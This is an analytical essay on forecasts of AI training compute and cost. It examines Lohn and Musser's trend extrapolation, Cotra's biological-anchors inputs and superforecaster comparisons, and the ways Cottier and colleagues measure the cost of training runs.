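Lohn and Musser started from a hypothetical model. They extended OpenAI's trend line to the end of 2021, which gave a training run of just over one million petaFLOP/s-days, and estimated that this run would cost over $450 million. On the same basis, GPT-3 had cost $1.65 million. This starting point suited their aim of finding out what continuing the trend would require, but it means their dates apply to a trend they suspected had already ended.

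At constant prices, the extrapolated cost passes the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory, in October 2022. In May 2023 it passes the $13.25 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it passes US GDP. GDP in 2026 is more than 7,000 times the cost of the laboratory, but the extrapolated cost grows from one to the other in three years and eight months. Someone who accepts the growth rate can therefore be very unsure of the spending limit and still believe that the trend has only a few years left.

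They also put the Apollo program in this series, at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, or $450 billion in today's money, which the line passes in October 2024. This figure looks about four times too high, because NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.5 percent of GDP, according to Carey, and one program cannot have cost more than the agency that ran it. A fourfold correction is two doublings, so it makes the date only seven months earlier.

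The formula reproduces the GDP date. GDP was about $23 trillion at the end of 2021, and ln($23 trillion ÷ $450 million) is 10.84. A doubling time of 3.4 months is a growth rate of 2.45 a year, and subtracting 0.03 for GDP growth of 3 percent leaves 2.42. Dividing 10.84 by 2.42 gives 4.5 years from the end of 2021, or June 2026.

Lohn and Musser then accounted for falling compute prices. They calculated that the cost would pass GDP in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Even if it doubled every year, the cost would still pass GDP before the end of the decade. They had little confidence in their price data, some of which they considered outdated or dubious, but argued that this was acceptable because prices barely affected their result.

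That holds only for the 3.4-month doubling time. The table below keeps their starting cost and GDP growth, and replaces the doubling time with the two that Sevilla and colleagues published in February 2022, shortly after Lohn and Musser's paper. It gives the years from the end of 2021 until the cost passes US GDP:

| Doubling time of compute | Constant prices | Compute per dollar doubles every 4 years | Compute per dollar doubles every 2 years |
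|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 5.7 months | 7.6 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 months | 13.4 | 17.0 | 23.4 |

The uncertainty about prices changes the date by less than a year in the top row and by ten years in the bottom row. (Lohn and Musser's dates are up to two months later than those in the top row, perhaps because they let prices start falling before the end of 2021.) Lohn and Musser checked that their conclusion held despite large errors in the price of computation, but they did not run the same check on the growth rate of compute.

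More recent forecasts assumed slower growth and put the same crossing about a decade later. Lennart Heim, a co-author of Sevilla's, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, as Meyer reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024). Sevilla told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency partly offset fourfold growth in compute. Epoch AI's median projection at the time reached $140 billion in 2030. If costs kept tripling from there, they would pass a GDP of about $30 trillion in 2035, which is consistent with Heim's warning. Sevilla described the projection as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", so, like Lohn and Musser's line, it shows only where costs would go if the growth rate did not change.

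Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. At that rate, raising the spending limit tenfold postpones the date when costs reach it by 1.8 years, about twice as long as on Lohn and Musser's line.

### Running out of chips

Besides money, Lohn and Musser considered whether there would be enough chips. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was 15.23 percent. At that rate, Nvidia would ship about 75 million GPUs a year. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that data centers also received 37 percent of its GPUs, or 28 million. Since Nvidia reportedly had 80 percent of the market for data-center accelerators (chips specialized for AI calculations), they estimated a total of 35 million accelerators a year.

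An accelerator lasts about three years in their calculation, so the largest possible training run would use three years' production, 105 million accelerators, continuously for three years. They assumed that each chip achieved 163 trillion FLOP/s, a speed researchers had measured on Nvidia's A100. Multiplying these figures gives 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, or about 19 billion petaFLOP/s-days. OpenAI's line rises from one million petaFLOP/s-days to roughly that level in four years, so by December 2025 a single model would have needed every accelerator in every data center.

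They admitted that the count of 35 million was probably much too high. Data center chips cost far more than gaming chips, so the 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue from data centers must correspond to a much smaller share of its chips. They argued that precision was unnecessary, because even a tenfold error would move the date only to December 2026.

The date moves to December 2026 if the true supply was ten times larger than Lohn and Musser thought. That caveat covers an underestimate of supply, but they overestimated it. The research firm TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-center GPUs shipped in 2023, 42 percent more than in 2022, as DatacenterDynamics reported. This implies about 2.6 million in 2022, less than a tenth of Lohn and Musser's 28 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips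 in total by late 2025. At 35 million a year, shipping that many would have taken seven months.

A supply ten times smaller moves the limit to about January 2025. Faster chips would offset part of this change, since Lohn and Musser held performance per chip constant, and it has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. They were also generous in assuming that one model could train for three years on all the world's accelerators. Nobody would do that, and Nvidia had said that running finished models, which needs the same chips, took 80 to 90 percent of the compute in AI applications. On the 3.4-month trend, their answer therefore holds even if their data are off by more than a factor of ten.

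It still holds because a tenfold error moves the date by 11 months at that rate. With a slower trend, the same error would move the date much further, especially since the supply of chips also grows. Lohn and Musser kept annual production at 35 million, which amounts to setting h to zero. A reader had objected to this kind of assumption in the comments on *On AI and Compute*, arguing that if someone was willing to pay for a huge number of processors, manufacturers would build more factories, and each chip might even become cheaper as they gained experience. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.40 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, the net rate is 0.30, and a tenfold error in the supply moves the date by more than three years.

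### Coordinating thousands of chips

Lohn and Musser's third argument is that very large models are hard to train even with unlimited money and chips. Developers used to give each processor a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the data. The largest models no longer fit in one processor's memory, so developers put different layers on different processors and also split single layers across several.

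Lohn and Musser's example is Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021. One copy occupied 280 GPUs because 35 servers held the layers and each layer was spread over the eight GPUs in a server. They write that eight copies ran at once on a total of 4,480 GPUs, but eight copies would occupy only 2,240, so either there were sixteen copies or the total is wrong.

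A processor that holds one part of a network has to wait for results from the processors that hold earlier parts. As developers add processors, the messages between them multiply and begin to queue, so the processors spend more of their time idle. Lohn and Musser call this arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and note that some experts doubted whether developers could spread a transformer over many more processors than they already had.

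Using OpenAI's formulas for the minimum compute at a given model size, they also calculated that training a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take 7,600 GPUs running for a year and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year and cost over $2 billion. By their estimate of 35 million accelerators, 83,000 GPUs is a negligible 0.2 percent of a year's supply. By TechInsights' count of 3.76 million for 2023, it is over 2 percent, but a rich buyer could still obtain that many. So neither money nor chip supply ruled these models out, and the case against them rested on the difficulty of coordinating so many chips.

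Coordination is also the only limit they do not quantify. They do not estimate how much speed a training run loses as it adds processors, or how many processors are too many, so their argument cannot be used to calculate a date. Coordination was a reasonable worry in 2021, when few developers had used more than several thousand GPUs at once. But engineers can solve such problems gradually, and Epoch AI lists running more chips in parallel as one of the three sources of growth in training compute since 2020.

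### What a broken trend leaves open

Lohn and Musser concluded that growth with a 3.4-month doubling time would end within two to three years, if it had not already ended. Their evidence is strong. If extended, the trend reaches absurd sums of money and impossible numbers of chips within five years, and a tenfold error in the inputs shifts those dates by only about a year.

They also saw signs that the break had come. For the day of GPT-3's release, the line predicted a model of 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days, and GPT-3 took about 3,600. Nvidia had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000, and if someone had released one in October 2021 it would have been a year behind the line. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that the 3.4-month doubling continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, which is hard to square with a model at less than a fifth of the predicted size.)

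But these two models also show that compute can still grow quickly after a break from the trend. From GPT-3 in May 2020 to the hypothetical model of October 2021, compute would have grown 11.5-fold in 17 months, a doubling time of 4.8 months. Growth at this pace falls steadily further behind a trend that doubles every 3.4 months, but it still multiplies compute almost sixfold every year.

Lohn and Musser also concluded from the broken trend that progress in AI would depend much more on better algorithms, skilled researchers and tailoring methods to particular problems than on large increases in compute. If compute was becoming less important, trying to outspend rivals on it made little sense, so they recommended that the US government invest in education, make more visas available to AI researchers, and give academics technical training as well as computing time.

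The time-to-limit calculation proves that the assumed growth rate will not persist, because spending would eventually exceed the limit. Any slower rate, including zero, remains possible. Lohn and Musser accept that compute will keep growing and that the trend will probably slow gradually, but they do not estimate the new rate. Their conclusion about algorithms and talent depends on that rate, so the calculation cannot support it.

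The formula determines later growth only if spending reaches the limit and stays there. Cost can then grow only as fast as the limit, so compute grows at the rate p + h. Carey had this case in mind when he wrote that Moore's law could take over after the trend halted, and experiments would continue to grow slowly. If compute per dollar doubles every four years and the limit rises 3 percent a year, compute would grow by about 22 percent a year.

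Spending in 2021, however, was far below all of the limits. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $4.6 million. The old trend line passes the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023. If the cost instead starts with GPT-3 in May 2020 and grows 3.5-fold a year, it reaches that limit in the autumn of 2026, after more than six years of very fast growth.

By a rough estimate, compute growth would have to slow to one doubling about every 15 months before algorithms contributed as much as compute. Lohn and Musser report that by 2018, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with one twenty-fifth of the computation it had needed in 2012, so algorithmic efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. On OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, compute grew by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year and accounted for 82 percent of the combined improvement.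 If compute grew only fivefold a year, its share would fall to 75 percent. This estimate uses a single measure from image recognition, and Lohn and Musser point out that efficiency improved faster in some other fields. Even so, a break in the 3.4-month trend could clearly leave compute as the larger factor.

Lohn and Musser offered AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as an example of progress without record amounts of compute. It trained for a few weeks on 16 TPUs. That is good evidence that a well-chosen problem can yield a major result with little compute, but it isn't evidence about how fast the largest training runs grow.

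CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, where both of them worked, later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that access to compute was not their main or only constraint. More of them named talent than compute as important to the success of their projects. When CSET announced a talk by Musser about this research, it presented the finding alongside the claim that compute growth for the largest models was slowing. The survey supports the advice to train more people, since most researchers work on projects of ordinary size. But it is weak evidence about the growth of the largest runs, which depends on what the few companies that train frontier models can buy and choose to spend.

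## Forecasting price, spending and efficiency separately

Carey, like Lohn and Musser, assumed that training compute would keep growing at OpenAI's rate and worked out what this would cost. Cotra instead forecast how much someone would be willing to pay for the largest training run and how much computation a dollar would buy, then multiplied the two to get the run's compute. She also capped spending, so in her forecast the largest run can never cost more than the economy produces.

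She also multiplied by a third factor:

effective compute = computation per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic efficiency

If better methods let a developer reach the same result with a tenth of the operations needed in 2020, each operation counts as ten 2020 operations. This adjustment doesn't change how many operations the developer runs or what they cost, so a forecast of training cost needs only price and spending. Cotra also needed efficiency because she wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. She estimated the compute this would take with 2020 algorithms from six comparisons with biology. They range from the computation a human brain performs while growing up to all the computation animal nervous systems have performed over evolution.

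### The three curves

Each factor follows a logistic curve, which levels off at a maximum. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onward were:

| Factor | Value in 2025 | Doubling time at first | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 4 × 10^17 FLOP | 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | 2 years | 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, growing 3 percent a year |
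| Algorithmic efficiency | | 2 to 3 years | 10 to 100,000 times the starting level |

She expected spending to rise much faster until 2025. The most expensive run in a published paper, for DeepMind's AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. Reaching $1 billion in five years would take ten doublings, or one every six months, which she thought was consistent with recent growth and with the budgets of companies like Google. She also guessed that companies had already spent two to eight times AlphaStar's cost on unreleased models, in which case seven to nine doublings would be enough.

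For the years after 2025, Cotra asked what a company would pay if it believed it could train a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019. A large technology company might also borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, or another $100 billion to $500 billion. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one such project. Salaries, data and preliminary experiments would make the whole project two to ten times as expensive as the compute for its final run, so she allowed $100 billion for the final run. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means doubling every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two. Doubling every two years would bring spending to $181 billion in 2040.

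She based the ceiling on government megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years (an average of 0.3 percent a year), and the Apollo program cost 3.6 percent over its four peak years (0.9 percent a year). The Apollo average is nearly twice the 0.5 percent that Carey gave for NASA's peak budget. One percent of US GDP was $233 billion in 2021. If the ceiling rises by 3 percent a year from there and spending doubles every two years, spending reaches the ceiling in about 2042, according to the time-to-limit formula. Halving the ceiling would move that date only two years earlier.

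Her rate for computation per dollar is a compromise between two trends. Moore's law, with a doubling time of one to two years, had worked reasonably well until the mid-2000s, but from about 2008 to 2018 computation per dollar had doubled only every three to four years. She thought the recent trend was more informative and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware technology, so she did not want to assume that the slow rate of one decade would hold for several more. A technical adviser had also told her that the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, was a bigger improvement on the V100 than she would expect from the slow trend.

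Cotra also listed specific improvements that could make computation about 144 times cheaper in roughly 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks this down into a factor of 3 from better transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for AI, and a factor of 2 each from manufacturers spreading their research costs over longer periods, buyers using each chip for longer, and economies of scale. A 144-fold improvement over 20 years is a doubling time of 2.8 years, a little slower than the 2.5 years in her model. The gain from designing chips for AI can happen only once, and without it the remaining 24-fold improvement has a doubling time of 4.4 years. Cotra considered these price forecasts the numbers in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts.

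She spent even less time on algorithmic efficiency. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She lengthened this halving time to two to three years because researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark, but nobody has a transformative model on which to measure progress. She also capped the total gain, with a lower cap for biological comparisons under which transformative AI needs little compute to begin with.

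### How fast compute grows in the forecast

In Cotra's forecast, spending doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year, and computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 1.32-fold a year. Together, these rates make the compute of the largest run grow about 1.9-fold a year after 2025, doubling every 13 months. This is slower than the 2.3-fold yearly growth that Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale models, which is a doubling every 9.9 months. Improving algorithms raise the growth of effective compute to between 2.4-fold and 2.6-fold a year.

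Up to 2025, spending grows fourfold a year, so with the same price trend compute grows 5.3-fold. Compute growth in her forecast therefore slows sharply in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she began the curves in that year because she expected the rapid scale-up to last until then and slow afterward. Growth slows again in the 2040s, when spending nears its ceiling and can grow only 3 percent a year. Compute then grows 1.36-fold a year until prices stop falling, which would happen in about 2078 if they fell at a constant pace.

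Cotra's forecast depends heavily on when the first bend occurs. In a year of fourfold growth, spending doubles twice, which would take four years on her later curve. Each year that the boom continues past 2025 therefore puts spending another three years ahead of her forecast. The model assumes the 2025 date rather than deriving it. Cotra argued that excitement about AI would be enough to attract funding for runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if they produced little beyond promising research. This suggests that larger runs would need better evidence of a return, but not when that evidence would arrive.

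### A tenfold correction to the starting price

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, which two doublings would raise to 4 × 10^17 by 2025. She assumed that a developer rented V100 chips for about $1 an hour and ran them at a third of their peak speed. The V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which gives 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so her estimate was reasonable given her assumptions.

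Two years later she decided the assumptions had been wrong and raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar quotes her three reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The V100 was already becoming outdated in 2020, and the A100 that replaced it at the end of the year was two to three times more powerful per dollar. Big companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price. Developers had also learned to use their chips more fully, raising utilization from about a third of peak speed to perhaps a half. The midpoints of the ranges give a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or 9.4. The low ends give 6 and the high ends 13.5, so the corrected figure is uncertain by about a factor of two.

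She left the growth rate alone, but the new starting level differs from the old one by a factor of 9.4, equivalent to eight years of falling prices at her rate. By 2050, this changes how much computation a dollar buys by as much as shortening the halving time of prices from 3.7 years to 2.5 would.

The correction also brings forward the date when the largest run reaches any given size. In the period when her forecast has compute growing by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, that date comes 3.6 years earlier. On OpenAI's much steeper trend, the same correction would bring it forward by only 11 months.

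In the same 2022 update, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The new price figure contributed to this, but less than her revised view of what an AI system would need to be able to do. She also became slightly less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, because a fall in the stock market had hit technology companies hard.

### Superforecasters on spending and prices

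The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Either 31 or 32 of them answered each of three questions close to Cotra's inputs: the cost of compute for the largest AI experiment, the lowest price of computing speed, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Hadshar inferred growth rates from their median answers for different years. Her comparison gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years, but the table below uses the two years derived in Cotra's report. The last column comes from the superforecasters' median answers for the 5th and 95th percentiles.

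| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17, later 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
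| Halving time of compute required | 2 to 3 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |

A cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches about $300 million in 2050, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. Even with the most aggressive figures, $70 million doubling every 6.7 years, the cost doesn't reach $1 billion until 2050.

The two forecasts differ so much partly because Cotra worked backward from what a company could afford, while many superforecasters took the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. They pointed out that Meta and Google were cutting costs and that developers might run short of text for training larger language models. Some thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years.

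The old trend also influenced them. One team wrote that a model on the trend line in 2021 would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. It also cited an AI Impacts note for the argument that the trend could not last because it would reach $200 billion in 2023 or 2024. The numbers match Carey's, but his argument rules out only the old pace and is not evidence for a doubling time of 8.4 years.

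One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data for their price forecasts. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available. Some of the remaining disagreement with Cotra comes from the wording of the question, which covered the retail price of a chip at its release and excluded both the discounts that large buyers get and savings specific to AI, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Without the sixfold gain from AI chips, Cotra's list of improvements has a doubling time of 4.4 years, close to the superforecasters' 4.1.

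Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and kept her biological estimates. The probability that someone could afford the required compute by 2050 fell from 46 percent to 20 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The aggressive ends of the ranges gave a date of about 2065, and the conservative ends gave one after 2100.

Most of the 40-year delay comes from spending. By 2050, Cotra's spending curve is at or near its ceiling of about $550 billion, more than 1,800 times the superforecasters' $300 million. With her original starting price, a dollar then buys only about seven times as much computation on her curve as on theirs. Together these differences come to 4.1 orders of magnitude, almost four-fifths of which is due to spending. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic efficiency, but their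 forecast covered only image recognition. When Hadshar lengthened their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years to allow for this, the results barely changed.

When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75 percent for transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35 percent. The 2090 date was not their own prediction. The exercise is best read as an informative test of how the model responds to its inputs. It is less informative about future spending, since the largest training run had already cost more by 2023 than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024.

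### Single values and a disputed price trend

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett praises the report but objects to how it handles uncertainty. Cotra used a probability distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude for the compute required for transformative AI, but single values for prices, spending and efficiency. Her 46 percent probability of transformative AI by 2050 therefore reflects uncertainty about how much compute is necessary but not about how much will be affordable. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection and added that the model should have let growth rates change over time.

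The omitted uncertainty is large even for prices alone. If the price of computation halved every 2, 2.5 or 4 years, a dollar would buy 5,800, 1,000 or 76 times as much computation, respectively, after the 25 years to 2050. Spending adds more uncertainty. Cotra tried alternative assumptions, including a conservative $300 million for the largest run in 2025, but she did not say how likely each was.

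This matters more for forecasting training costs than for forecasting the date of transformative AI. The biological estimates already make the distribution for that date very wide, so an extra order of magnitude or two of uncertainty would widen it only somewhat. A commenter on Barnett's post noted that it would widen in both directions, making both transformative AI by 2030 and very late dates more likely. For training costs, however, Cotra's model gives a single line, with no indication of how far off it might be. Later models, such as Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, give ranges for such inputs.

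Barnett also objected that prices would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed. He expected the halving time to stay at three to four years or get longer as chips approach physical limits, and cited an estimate of 3.5 years for the previous decade. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. He saw the decades-long run of the older, faster trend as weak evidence that it would return, and a single good chip as even weaker evidence. He gave a 20 percent chance that growth in price-performance would robustly speed up over the next 20 years and keep up that pace for 30 more.

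Other data from the time support him. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* reports that the cheapest hardware prices fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017, or halved every 3.0 to 4.8 years. But the earlier estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* range from 2.3 to 4.4 years, so Cotra's rate was optimistic but within the range. Epoch AI's own measurement for graphics chips was later about 2.5 years. A commenter also suggested that prices for AI training could fall faster than general computing prices for at least a few years, and perhaps a decade, because of specialized chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic.

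A different commenter doubted that any such trend could continue for long, because the industry had sustained it by building ever more expensive factories. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, and one that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. The world economy takes about 25 years to double. At these rates, a single factory would cost 1 percent of world GDP by about 2047 and all of it by about 2080, close to the date when Cotra's price curve would reach its maximum. Someone replied that newer factories also produce far more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly constant. That is a good answer as long as somebody can pay for the next factory, but the skeptical commenter pointed out that manufacturers cannot simply build one at a fiftieth of the scale.

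Barnett may well be right about the long run, but his correction changes the forecast less than one might expect. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years, a dollar in 2050 buys about one-seventh as much computation as on Cotra's original curve. But her 2022 correction to the starting level raised that amount 9.4-fold. With both corrections, a dollar in 2050 buys about 30 percent more computation than she first predicted. In the years just after 2025, when spending still doubles every two years, the slower price trend reduces the growth of compute only from 1.87-fold to 1.72-fold a year.

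### Why forecast the parts separately

Critics of Cotra's inputs have mostly kept her model. Barnett valued the report because others could build their own versions on top of it. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn changed her inputs and code and got much earlier dates. He later wrote that his median for human-level AI had moved to 2030 or earlier. Hadshar used the same model to get a date around 2090. Two people with forecasts this far apart can compare them input by input and find that they disagree mainly about spending, which they could not do if each had extended a single trend line for compute.

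Forecasters who estimate price, spending and efficiency separately can also correct one estimate without discarding the others. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replacing only Cotra's figure for algorithmic efficiency would have brought her forecast close to what many people expected by 2026. Cotra made her tenfold price correction without changing her spending curve. A forecast based only on a doubling time for compute would have had no separate price estimate to correct.

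In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI could arrive. For training costs, those limits are only as good as the ceiling on spending. Cotra based her ceiling on a comparison with two government projects, but it has little effect on her forecast before the late 2030s. Until then, the forecast cost of the largest run depends on the $1 billion starting point and the two-year doubling time, which she based on her judgment of what companies would pay.

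Errors in the separate forecasts can multiply. If a forecaster underestimates each of the three factors by a factor of 3, the forecast of effective compute is too low by a factor of 27. The errors are likely to be in the same direction because the factors share a cause. A commercial success with AI would increase spending on training runs and also fund more research into chips and algorithms. Cotra fixed each curve in advance, so more investment in the industry could not speed up any of them.

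## How the price of compute is measured and why it does not fall steadily

Renting an H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI spending in 2023 and 2024, cost almost 40 percent more in March 2026 than five months earlier. Cotra's model does not include such increases. It assumes that computation gets cheaper by the same percentage every year for decades, whatever happens to demand. The cost of a single training run can also differ by a factor of 20 depending on what one counts, so a forecaster has to choose a measure before comparing costs with a spending limit.

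### Three ways to price a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced models that were among the ten largest at their release, from late 2015 to the end of 2023. The acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware:

acquisition cost = number of chips × price per chip × server factor × network factor

The server factor averages 1.64 and covers the rest of the machine that holds the chips. The network factor is 1.23 and covers the equipment that connects the machines. Nvidia's A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying this price by both factors gives a cost of about $30,000 for each chip in a working cluster.

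A developer still owns the hardware after the run. The amortized cost therefore includes only the value that the hardware loses while the model trains. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude or 28 percent a year:

value at start = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortized cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

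There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is 0.32, a straight-line approximation to the 28 percent loss. After a year, the $30,000 A100 is worth about $22,000, and an hour of training on it costs 81 cents. The developer also pays for electricity:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × share of that power used × data-center overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

Energy makes up 9 percent of the total on average. The depreciation rate of 0.14 is a guess, but using 0.10 or 0.18 instead changes the estimates by only 10 to 15 percent, because hardware that loses value faster is also worth less when the run begins. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI had instead spread the purchase price evenly over two years, which gives a cost about 1.5 times as high for new hardware.

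The rental cost needs only one multiplication:

rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an acquisition cost of $800 million and an amortized cost, including energy, of $40 million. The amortized cost is 5 percent of the acquisition cost, about the share of its purchase price that new hardware loses in two months, or that two-year-old hardware loses in three and a half. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice the amortized ones on average, partly because cloud companies add a profit and partly because their prices cover buildings and staff, which the amortized cost leaves out.

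Few reported costs are available to check these estimates against. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with a rental estimate of $1.5 million and an amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, the developers' figures imply roughly $1.2 million, between an amortized estimate of $0.8 million and a rental estimate of $2 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized cost for frontier models but consider it accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs.

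All three measures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Including this extra compute raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost to $90 million. For the four models Cottier and colleagues examined, research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost.

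The right measure depends on the question. Acquisition cost shows how much money a developer must raise before it can start, and amortized cost shows how much revenue the model must bring in to cover its training. If costs grow about 2.4-fold a year, the factor of 20 between the two measures shifts the date when spending reaches a given limit by more than three years.

### How fast each cost has grown

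| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without Google's chips | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 | 22 |
| Rental | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 | 36 |
| Acquisition | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 | 40 |

The growth rates for amortized and rental costs do not differ significantly, so rental prices work well enough for measuring growth even though they overstate the cost of individual models.

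Google's chips make a larger difference. Google did not sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what each version cost the company. For the TPU v4, they took the geometric mean of a manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 that a comparable GPU would have cost, which gave a little over $5,000. Their estimates for the earlier versions were about the same. Nvidia's prices rose over the same years, from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100. This difference probably explains why costs grow faster in the sample without Google's models.

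The selection of models also affects the comparison between amortized and acquisition costs. Training runs were getting about 1.2 times longer each year, so amortized cost should have grown faster than acquisition cost. Amortized cost grew 2.4 times a year, and dividing that by 1.2 gives an expected rate of 2.0 for acquisition cost, but the measured rate was 2.5. Cottier and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different models in each sample.

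"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" extends the amortized trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and projects that the most expensive publicly announced run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That 25-fold increase takes 3.7 years at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Given the interval for the growth rate, the date could fall anywhere from spring 2026 to November 2027. By acquisition cost, the trend passes $1 billion within three months of GPT-4's release and reaches about $26 billion by the start of 2027. The first billion-dollar training run could therefore be dated to 2023 or 2026, depending on which cost is used.

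### Compute grew faster than its cost

Training compute for the largest models grew by a factor of four to five a year, but its amortized cost grew by a factor of only 2.4. A dollar must therefore have bought 1.7 to 2.1 times as much computation each year as the year before. This is much faster than the usual trend in price-performance for AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports as 1.4-fold growth a year (0.14 orders of magnitude, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.18).

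That trend holds the number format fixed. It counts operations in FP32, a format that stores each number in 32 bits, while developers were moving to formats with fewer bits. The full subtraction, in orders of magnitude per year, is:

| | Compute grows 4 times a year | Compute grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Growth of amortized cost | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Price-performance in FP32 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
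| Remainder | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Remainder over eight years | 4.5 times | 27 times |

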